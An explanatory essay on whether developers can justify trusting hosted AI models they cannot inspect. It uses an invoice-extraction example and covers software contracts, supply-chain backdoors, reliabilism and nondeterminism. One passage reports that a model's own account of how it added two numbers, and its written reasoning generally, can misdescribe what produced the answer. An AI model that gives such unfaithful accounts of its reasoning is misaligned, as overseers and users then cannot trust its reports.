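# Trusting the output of AI models whose logic programmers cannot inspect

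## What a developer relies on when calling a library and when calling a model

Programmers build most software from parts that other people wrote. The most common part is a library, a collection of ready-made functions that take data from a program and return a result. Programmers can now send many of the same tasks to another company's AI model. The provider is the company that trains or runs the model and sells access to it. The developer is the person or firm that builds an application on the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the application to use, which is often the developer. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and a developer can reach it only by sending requests.

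A developer who calls a library or a model depends on strangers' work and has to answer for the result to customers, auditors or an employer. The reasons the developer can give for relying on a library differ from those for relying on a model, though reading the code accounts for less of the difference than one might expect.

### Specification and software contract

A specification states what a program must do, and without one, no output is correct or wrong. Sorting a list is the standard small example, and its specification has two clauses: the output is in ascending order, and it contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Neither clause is enough alone, because a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second. In *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny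 for accessibility assessment* (2023), the two clauses take two lines of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and a proof by induction shows that only one output can meet both.

A software contract states the conditions a component's input must meet and the conditions its output will then meet. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, gave the example of a courier in Paris. If the client brings a parcel of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, the courier must deliver it within four hours; if the parcel is too heavy, the courier has no obligation. In software, the caller must meet the precondition and the function must then meet the postcondition, so a broken precondition is a bug in the calling program and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, the caller has no obligations beyond the written conditions.

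Such a contract lets a developer make promises to other people. Suppose a program sorts a company's unpaid invoices by due date and pays the first hundred. Without referring to the sorting code, the developer can use the contract's two clauses to assure the finance director that no invoice still unpaid was due before one the program paid, and that the sort didn't lose or duplicate any invoices.

A library function may not meet its contract. TimSort is the default sorting method in Python, Java and Android, on billions of devices. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order and records their lengths. It reserves little memory for this record because each length is supposed to exceed the sum of the next two, but the code enforced this only among the latest three entries. In 2013 de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues tried to prove TimSort correct and could not, because three entries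 were too few. They then built a list that made the program crash. They fixed the code by checking four entries, and proved the fixed version correct in more than two million inference steps.

In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues succeeded in verifying another of Java's sorting routines. Besides the two clauses, their specification requires that the routine always finish, raise no error and change nothing else in memory. They proved that the default algorithm meets this specification for every input. To make the proof manageable, they first split one large piece of the code into smaller ones, so strictly the theorem is about the reorganised version.

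### The invoice example

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month as PDFs, scans and phone photographs. Its payments program sends each one to a hosted model with a written instruction (the prompt) and gets back four fields: supplier, date, tax and total. The program then schedules the payment and books the tax. The company wrote the program itself, so it is both developer and deployer.

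An output is wrong if any of the four fields differs from what the invoice shows. The supplier must match the right entry in the company's register, the date must be the date of issue, and the two amounts must be correct to the cent. If the invoice shows no tax, the tax field should be blank. An answer that the program cannot parse does not count as wrong, because the program detects it and can query the model again or pass the invoice to a clerk. The operational profile is the mix of invoices the company actually receives, with the frequency of each kind. The failure probability is the chance that an invoice drawn from that mix gets a wrong output.

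Suppose a clerk can process an invoice by hand for €2, and a wrong output discovered after payment costs an average of €40 in staff time, fees and unrecovered money. If the company uses the model for 10,000 invoices a month and the failure probability is 1%, it has 100 wrong outputs and loses €4,000, compared with €20,000 for processing every invoice by hand. The two methods cost the same at a failure probability of 5%, leaving aside the provider's charges and the clerks' own mistakes.

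A developer has to care about which errors occur as well as how many, because the average doesn't show how serious each error is. A misread date may lead to a late fee. If a decimal point is misplaced, the company pays €84,000 on an invoice for €8,400. If the model names the wrong supplier, the money goes to someone who may not return it. A tax error that recurs on every invoice from one supplier ends up in the company's tax return.

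Most of the payments program is ordinary code. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides applications of this kind into an outer shell, a layer that composes prompts, and the model itself. The usual software tests still work in the shell, which handles jobs such as parsing fields and retrying failed requests, but the model is the difficult part.

### How a model produces the total

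A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of a text, then shifts the weights slightly to make the fragment that came next more probable. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. When a request arrives, software converts it, including any image, into numbers. It then uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats, so it produces a total such as "1,240.00" a few characters at a time.

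This process contains no instruction to find the word "Total" and copy the amount beside it. The engineers wrote the training procedure, which produced weights that yield the right amount on most invoices. When the amount is wrong, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

### How little programmers know about their libraries

Few programmers read the library code they install, so a fair comparison with models can't assume that they do. In a survey of 285 Rust developers reported in *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024), only 24% said they always or often review the incoming code before they add or update a package. These were active contributors to popular packages, so the figure for programmers at large is presumably lower. One reason is the number of packages involved. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites an estimate that installing an average package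 from npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries, means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

Developers often have no source code to read. In a blog post, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), the programmer Russ Cox observed that everyone now runs binaries, the machine-code files that computers execute, "with no available source code at all". Libraries whose source code is published can also have serious faults, and Cox describes several in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025). The encryption library OpenSSL answered a certain malformed message with chunks of the server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. The logging library Log4j would download and run a stranger's code when it logged text in a certain format. In the compression project xz, an attacker spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust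 and then planted a backdoor. It was discovered because an engineer noticed that his login service was using too much processor time.

Developers of free libraries seldom offer compensation either. *The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, provides software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes the developers' liability for damages.

A programmer who reads every line of a program's source code still can't be sure what the computer will do. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler, which is itself a program, translates source code into a binary. Thompson altered a compiler to add a secret password, known only to him, whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he also made the compiler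 insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source, and every new compiler and login program built with the altered compiler would still be compromised. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson built this attack, which according to Cox took 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. David A. Wheeler's "diverse double-compiling" defends against it by rebuilding the suspect compiler from its source with the help of an independent compiler and comparing the results. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) describes this method, which hardly anyone uses.

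So ordinary trust in libraries does not rest on inspection. Half of the developers whom Hamer and colleagues surveyed let a contributor's reputation decide how carefully they look, and many named a package's popularity. These signals are weak, as OpenSSL's users found out, but they concern a fixed object. Cox describes a public database that holds a cryptographic fingerprint of every published version of every library in the language Go. The fingerprint ensures that version 1.28.4 is the same code for everyone, today and tomorrow, though it does not make the code trustworthy. When one user finds a bug, all users can therefore know about it, describe it and avoid it.

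### Where a model differs

A library function can have a complete specification, but nobody has one for the invoice task. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates the statement of a task from the means of verifying a solution. "Solve x³ − x = 0" states the task fully, and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "Return the total" can be ambiguous, because an invoice may show a total of €5,000 and, after a deposit, an amount due of €3,000, and the prompt may not make clear which one the company wants. Someone also has to look at the invoice to check the answer, because no formula can confirm it from the image. Many providers can force the output into a fixed format, but this mostly governs syntax, so a correctly formatted total can still be wrong.

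A longer prompt helps up to a point. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left half of them out of each prompt and measured how often models met the omitted ones anyway. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. But accuracy on the stated requirements could fall by 19% as their number grew. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones presumably handle long instructions better. The instructions are still in ordinary language, and someone has to think of each requirement before adding it to the prompt.

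There is also no complete description of the inputs on which a model fails. TimSort crashed on lists with a particular pattern of ordered stretches, and until the bug was fixed, a developer could have written a precondition excluding that pattern. A model may misread a 3 as an 8 on a clean scan yet read a crumpled photograph correctly. The developer can list known weak spots, such as handwriting, but the model may still fail on an invoice that has none of them. In Meyer's terms, the contract is full of hidden clauses, and when an output is wrong, nobody can show that the caller broke one.

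A model may also return different totals when sent the same invoice twice, partly because of deliberate random choice and partly because of how the provider's machines do the arithmetic.

Finally, the provider can change the model while the payments program is running. Many providers offer a pinned version, a model name that they say will always refer to the same model, but the developer has only the name and no file to fingerprint. A change over time in what a name returns, announced or not, is called drift. Even announced updates can make results worse. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of two model families, most results held steady or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Given the same prompts, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. Providers also remove features. An article that O'Reilly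 republished notes that Anthropic used to let developers write the opening words of a model's answer to control its form, but dropped this for new models from Claude 4.6 onward.

The risk of silent change comes from hosting and isn't specific to AI. A hosted exchange-rate service can also change overnight, while a developer who downloads a model with published weights can store the file, fingerprint it and keep it unchanged for years. The downloaded model still lacks a specification and still makes scattered errors, because both problems come from learning.

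### A model that writes code and a model that runs on every case

A developer can use a model to write a program and then keep the program. For example, some of the company's suppliers may send invoices as structured data files with labelled fields. A model can write the code that extracts the total from such a file. A programmer reads and tests the code once, freezes it, and never calls the model again for those invoices. The code is ordinary software, so programmers can check it with any of their usual methods, including proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a Lean translation of a sorting function of about sixty lines of Rust. Lean is a language for machine-checked proofs, and in it the sorting contract becomes a theorem that a computer can check.

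Programs that models write also have the weaknesses of ordinary software, because they rely on libraries. AI coding assistants are no more careful than people about what they install. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports that assistants installing research software opened the packages' trust declarations in fewer than 1% of trials and verified none of them.

The company wants a model because no one knows how to write a short program that can handle photographs and scans of invoices in every layout. The payments program calls the model for each invoice, 120,000 times a year, and each call could introduce an error that no earlier review has covered. This is the harder use to justify, and the developer has to look for other grounds for trusting the output.

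### Four kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | What the developer can then state | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for all inputs | Every input that meets the precondition gets a correct output | A complete specification, and code that a prover can handle |
| Statistical bound on failures | The failure probability is below a certain figure, with a certain confidence | Test invoices that match the operational profile, and a model that stays the same |
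| Check on each output | This output passed these tests | Tests that catch the errors that matter |
| Promise to pay for errors | If the output is wrong, a named party bears the loss | A contract or law that covers the case, and a party able to pay |

A failure probability, a check, a promise to pay and a proof address different concerns, and strength in one does not carry over to another. A failure probability below 1% describes the month's invoices as a whole, so the €84,000 payment now waiting for approval could still be wrong. A check can show that this payment contains an error if the net amount and the tax do not add up to the total, but it will miss a wrong supplier, because the sum is still correct. A promise to pay does not itself prevent errors, though it may give the party who makes it a reason to prevent some. Proof is the strongest of the four and the least available here, because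 nobody has formally defined what it means for an arbitrary photograph to show a total of €1,240. A developer could, however, prove in an afternoon that the short piece of code that adds the net amount to the tax is correct.

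## What inspecting the logic would provide, and whether trust requires it

Reading a program's logic can support claims about inputs that nobody has tried, as the proof of the repaired TimSort does for every list. It can also expose a program that gives right answers for bad reasons. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Similarly, an invoice model might return the largest amount on the page as the total, which would be right on most invoices but wrong on one that also printed the customer's larger credit limit.

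A developer who calls a hosted model can't inspect it in this way. Philosophers of science have long debated whether people can justifiably believe the results of a process they can't inspect, first with computer simulations and then with machine learning.

### Three obstacles to inspection

Providers of hosted models usually keep the weights secret because they make money by selling access to the models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes such proprietary black boxes from functions too complicated for anyone to understand. A simple function may be able to replace a secret one. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 facts about a defendant. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does,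 though she sees no obvious way to make money by selling them.

Publishing a model's weights removes the secrecy, but a developer who downloads them gets a file of several billion unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models, traced how one of them added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. The tracing explained that one output, but the team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts were partial. Tracing also requires the weights, so the payments company could not do it on a hosted model.

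The developer could instead ask the model why it returned €1,240, but the reply is another output and need not match the earlier calculation. When the Anthropic team asked their model how it had added the two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Experiments have also repeatedly shown that the reasoning a model writes before answering can omit what led to the answer.

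Separate explanation tools have a related problem. LIME, for example, varies an input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results around that one case. Rudin argues that no such explanation can be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. In her example, journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, other than through the correlation of race with age and criminal record. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) adds that the explanation tool is itself opaque, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to believe it.

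Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, is more hopeful, because researchers can test an explanation. They can mask the part of an image that a tool highlights and see whether the output changes, or compare several tools with one another. The payments company can run the masking test on a hosted model, since it only needs to send requests. It could blank out the amount beside "Total" on a few hundred invoices. If the model still returned the right figure, it would be getting it from somewhere else on the page, perhaps by adding up the lines. The test would not show how the model uses the amount when it is visible, or what it does with a layout outside the sample. For the developer, then, an explanation is mostly useful for finding faults and is weak evidence that there are none.

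### Essential epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the problem its standard form in 2009. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. By this definition, most software libraries are opaque to most of their users, though a user could remedy that by studying the code. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, calling a process *essentially* epistemically opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

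*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) restates this in terms of justification. The relevant elements are the steps of an argument for the result, and a person would need to have access to every step and be able to check them all in a finite time. A programmer who understands the processor can do this for a program that prints "hello world", but not for a language model. Suppose a model has ten billion weights and uses each of them in one multiplication and one addition for every fragment of text. Someone checking one operation a second would need more than 600 years to check the operations behind the first few characters of "1,240.00".

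Humphreys thought computations were opaque mainly because of their speed, so one slowed down enough would become transparent. This seems right for a simulation that solves known equations, but less convincing for a learned model. After 600 years, the checker would know that the machine had done its arithmetic correctly, but not whether the invoice says €1,240, because no specification connects those multiplications to what is on the page. A developer with full access to the steps would therefore learn less than someone reading sorting code.

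If justification requires surveying the steps, nobody is justified in believing any output of such a model. Durán and Formanek reject the condition.

### Computational reliabilism

Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next will probably be good too, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works.

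Durán and Formanek applied this to simulations, and Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from what he calls reliability indicators, which are methods, measurements and practices outside the algorithm.

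Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do. They hold that a researcher who relies on a testing method must be able to give reasons for thinking it works, and those reasons may need support in turn. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. At the payments company, it would in practice end with a clerk reading the invoice, because the company has long accepted clerks' readings as correct.

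The 2018 paper names four sources of reliability, the first of which has two parts. Applied to the invoice model, they look like this:

| Source of reliability | What the company could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: the program correctly implements its design | Test the ordinary code that parses amounts and dates | Does not reach the model, which has no detailed design to compare it with |
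| Validation: the results match the world | Compare the model's four fields with clerks' readings of the same invoices | The sample may lack the invoices that cause trouble |
| Robustness analysis: different models agree | Send the same invoices to other models and compare the totals | The models may make the same mistake |
| History of successes and failures | Keep a record of errors that suppliers and auditors report | The record may concern an earlier model |
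| Expert knowledge | Ask bookkeepers which layouts and tax rules are easy to misread | One person's experience may be unusual |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source on its own, and verification and validation stronger ones. Trust in the invoice model depends mostly on validation, since verification covers only the surrounding code.

In his later work Durán sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, the use of established knowledge from the field, and scrutiny by the people who have to accept the results. He added the last two because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it scored about 95%. Durán argues that this score does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and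 social conditions, and the network's only input was faces.

Accuracy deserves more weight in the invoice case because the total is on the page and two careful clerks will nearly always agree about it. Established knowledge still matters in some cases. If the people who labelled the test invoices recorded the amount due after a deposit, but the accounts need the full total, a high score would show that the model reliably extracts the wrong figure.

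### Rare errors that a good average hides

Humphreys accepted a form of reliabilism but thought that counting correct outputs was not enough. Some errors hardly affect the success rate because they are so rare, but are serious enough that we should stop trusting the system. Durán calls these "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and gives the example of a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspect until it places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

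The €84,000 payment on an invoice for €8,400 is an error of this kind. If it were the only mistake in a month of 10,000 invoices, the model would have been right on the other 9,999. If the supplier kept the extra €75,600, the mistake would have cost €7.56 for every invoice processed, compared with €2 for a clerk to do the work. Showing that such errors are that rare would also take a great many test invoices.

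Durán replies with four conditions for deciding what to believe after a serious error. One separates random failures from systematic ones. If the same serious error recurs when users run the algorithm again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic; if it does not, it may have been a random failure that leaves the general assessment intact. Another condition limits each indicator to the circumstances in which it holds. If experts validated a face-recognition program on uncovered faces, their validation no longer supports confidence in it once people start wearing masks. Users should then suspend their confidence until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.

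The remaining two conditions deal with bad or missing indicators. Users must give up an indicator when a better one undermines it, as knowledge about the causes of crime undermines the measurement of faces. When no indicator covers a problem, Durán relies on people to notice it and lets their judgement override the other indicators. He cites NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Her doctors could have caught the mistake by checking her medical history.

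For the invoice model, this is sensible advice about what to do after an error. The company would run the €8,400 invoice through the model again. If the result was €84,000 a second time, the company would stop using the model for that supplier, and perhaps for every supplier that prints amounts in the same way. But the conditions apply only once somebody has noticed the error, and by then the program may have paid. A random error also costs as much as a systematic one, so calling it bad luck may preserve the belief that the model is generally reliable, but it doesn't make the next large payment safer. Durán says that his subject is when to keep or withdraw confidence, not how to prevent errors, and that his conditions will probably not cover every case. He also replies that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. This is a fair philosophical reply, but the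 finance director can still ask for a second check of large payments.

### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque process

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects to reliabilism on different grounds. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. Koskinen accepts the widely held view that this requires trust and not just reliance. Unlike reliance, trust can be betrayed, so its only proper objects are agents who can take responsibility for what they do. This view can account for scientists' dependence on instruments because somebody understands them. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it.

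An essentially opaque model breaks the chain, because even the people who built it can't fully explain how it reaches its results. Koskinen argues that nobody can then take informed responsibility for the choices made inside it. She grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but objects that they treat trust as reliance and leave out responsibility.

Peters replies that the argument would also rule out trusting people, since human minds are opaque too. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the deposits in the image, describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses, but she can't list everything in her brain that led to the diagnosis. If trust required such a list, no scientist could trust another. And if her three reasons are enough, the builders of a model can offer similar ones.

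Koskinen had answered an earlier version of this argument. In her view, someone must be able to explain the criteria behind individual classifications on request, and the builders of an opaque model can't. They may still be morally or legally responsible for releasing it, but they don't know enough to vouch for its workings. Peters thinks this demands too little of them, because they choose the training data, test the model and can correct it. He asks them to make sure that the model is accurate, that experts have verified and validated it, that scientists in the relevant field helped to design and update it, that they monitor and control its performance, and that its explanations are understandable and sufficiently faithful. He also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees.

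Peters seems right that full transparency is too much to ask, since the payments company has never demanded it of its clerks. But his conditions are harder to meet with a hosted model, because they depend on the people who know the task working with the people who control the model. The company can measure accuracy on its own invoices, but it can't correct the weights or prevent an update. The provider, which controls the model, has probably never seen those invoices, so each can vouch for only part of what Peters requires. The company can at least answer for which invoices it tested, what error rate it accepted, and which payments it let through without further review. Whether it should also bear the loss is a separate moral and legal question.

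The reliability of a model's output doesn't settle what to do with it. Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting on a result. Smart, James and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that in some high-stakes fields reliabilism does not supply the moral justification a decision needs. On a smaller scale, a model may correctly read the total on an invoice for goods that never arrived, but that doesn't justify paying it.

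### Readable models and unexplained medicines

Some critics would rather avoid the problem by choosing models that people can read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The rule puts the burden of proof on the deployer, and hardly any black box would pass.

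Her main evidence is that making a model readable often doesn't make it less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team far more, because it led them to errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

An accurate model can still be unsafe to act on. Durán describes a system for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide whom to send home, it would have turned away some of the patients who most needed care. Someone who can read the model may spot the odd rule about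 asthma before that happens.

Rudin makes her claim chiefly for structured data, such as tables of meaningful quantities like age and number of arrests. She grants that neural networks have a large advantage in recognising images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those as well. A photographed invoice is an image, and no one has a short list of readable rules that turns its pixels into a total. Her argument applies fully at the next step, when the program has the supplier, date, tax and total as data and has to decide whether to pay. The company does not need an opaque model for that decision. Everyone can read a rule that holds any payment above three times the supplier's usual amount, and that rule would have stopped the €84,000 payment.

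Defenders of opaque models often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients get better justifies these treatments. Convincing but false explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Where people understand the causes poorly, a careful test of results can be better evidence than a plausible account of how something works. On this view, people who choose a less accurate model because they can read its logic are accepting avoidable errors in order to feel informed.

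One reply is that a doctor who can see why a program suggests a diagnosis may apply it better, so a slightly less accurate but inspectable program could still leave patients healthier. The comparison with drugs is also weaker for hosted models. A drug trial tests one compound at stated doses for a stated condition, and pharmacies sell the same compound the next year. A hosted model can change under the same name, and people use it for thousands of untested tasks. Medicine does show that a developer can do without an explanation, but only with something like a trial of what people are actually using.

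### Evidence for this model, this task and this month

Software that is reliable in one setting may fail in another. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up soon after launch because a number in its navigation software was too large for the space allotted to it. The software had worked properly on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently. Durán makes the same point about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. A provider's published score on other companies' documents is therefore weak evidence of how its model will perform on this company's invoices, especially if many of the company's suppliers are small firms that handwrite their bills.

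"Most of the time" is also too loose a standard. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the required rate of true beliefs rises with what is at stake. Suppose a clerk's check of an invoice costs €2 and would catch a misplaced decimal point, and the company would never recover an overpayment. On an invoice for €8,400, the check is worth its cost if the chance of a tenfold overpayment is greater than 1 in 37,800. On an invoice for €50, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 225. The same model can therefore be reliable enough to use without a check on the small invoice but not on the large one.

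Schmidt and Blatt also count the person who reads the output as part of the process. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An engineer who knows the system's limits will treat the label with caution, while a new user may take it as certain. Likewise, a clerk who has seen the model misread handwriting will check a handwritten bill more carefully than one who approves whatever appears on the screen.

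Most users can't make these assessments alone, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do much of the assessing. Certifiers would need a list of the main design choices, the problems the builders expect and the steps they have taken to address them. The theory therefore still requires a little transparency. Citing Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), Schmidt and Blatt argue that without some information about a system's inner workings, nobody can tell where its errors are likely to come from. With a hosted model, the provider has to supply that information.

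Even good evidence that a model is reliable can go out of date. If a company tested the model in March on a fair sample of its own invoices, it has a reason to believe the totals the model returned that month. If the provider replaces the model in April, or the company takes on 200 suppliers in a country with different tax rules, the March test no longer covers the process in use. The company then needs new results, or a good reason to think the change made no difference to its invoices.

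## Why the same request can return a different answer

If the payments program sends the same invoice to the model twice within a minute, the two totals may differ even though nobody has changed the model. If the requests are months apart, the provider may also have changed the model or the software around it. In both cases the developer sees only the two totals and can't tell from them why they differ.

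### Sampling and temperature

Engineers use the term "sampling" for the random choice of each next fragment. The model first gives every possible fragment a score. The software then divides each score by the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice is, and converts the result to a probability proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature). Many providers let the developer set the temperature.

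Suppose the model has written "1,24" and, at a temperature of 1, gives the digit 0 a 90% chance and the digit 8 a 10% chance. The chance of a 0 would be almost 99% at a temperature of 0.5 and 75% at a temperature of 2. The software can't divide by zero, so at a temperature of zero it takes the fragment with the highest score.

Random draws help with tasks that have many good answers, such as writing slogans. An invoice has one correct total, so a developer would normally set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, but some services don't allow it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) covers models from five providers and reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did not accept a temperature setting. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the 36 services tested, all of which host freely downloadable models, appeared to ignore the temperature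 in the request.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at a temperature of zero, identical requests can get different answers because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, a machine might keep only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each fragment of text, so rounding can still affect the answer.

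In normal use, a language model's calculation hardly ever depends on which of a graphics processor's cores finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025 that the common explanation for the changing order, that cores sharing a sum finish at unpredictable times, misses the main cause. One processor multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result each time.

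The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no customer can see or control. To save time, the server processes requests from many customers together as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can work through a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts.

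The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't affect the answer. But when two fragments have almost the same score, a rounding error can decide which ranks higher. The model continues from whichever fragment the software picked, so the rest of the text may differ much more.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights. The researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 distinct answers. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 fragments of text. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of the city.

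The researchers then rewrote the routines that do the additions so that their order no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers came out identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, still about 60% longer than the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a free program for running models on one's own machines, adopted the method. A developer who uses a hosted model has to wait for the provider to adopt it.

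Four invoice fields take far fewer than 102 fragments, so a short answer has fewer chances to diverge than an essay on Feynman. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in such reasoning can lead to different arguments and change a model's accuracy. Changing the number or type of graphics processors had effects similar to those of changing the batch size.

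### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

Even if the provider solved the rounding problem completely, a temperature of zero could still produce the same wrong answer every time. If an invoice says 1,248 and the model gives a final digit of 0 a 90% chance, a temperature of zero always returns 1,240, while random sampling would return the correct number about once in ten attempts. A temperature of zero reduces errors only because the model's first choice is usually right. On 100 invoices where the correct digit has a 90% chance, sampling would produce about ten errors and a temperature of zero would produce none.

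The company also seldom sends the same invoice twice, and a guarantee about identical requests doesn't cover even a second scan of the same page at a slightly different angle. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) reworded prompts with synonyms on a small older model at a temperature of zero, and the share of distinct answers rose from 24% to 57%. The study was small and counted differences in wording, not errors, but it shows how narrow a promise of repeatability is.

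Repeatability helps a programmer find out why the program paid the wrong amount, because she can reproduce the failure and see whether a new prompt fixes it. An auditor gets much of the same benefit if the company stores each output. Variation can also be useful, since two different totals for one invoice are a warning that the model's answer is uncertain.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In mid-2023 many users complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind it. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. GPT-4 got better at knowledge questions that take several steps to answer, and it answered sensitive questions less often. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You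 Deploy*, report that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed that GPT-4 had lost any ability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) recounts their objection to the mathematics test, which at first used 500 numbers, all prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "composite". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that used both kinds of number, and 51% is about the accuracy expected from random guessing if half the numbers were prime.

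Narayanan and Kapoor's (2023) objection to the programming test matters more for developers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they explained that the June version had begun to add text around its code. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had checked whether the whole answer would run unedited, not whether the code itself was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed and that users needed slightly different prompts to use the same ability.

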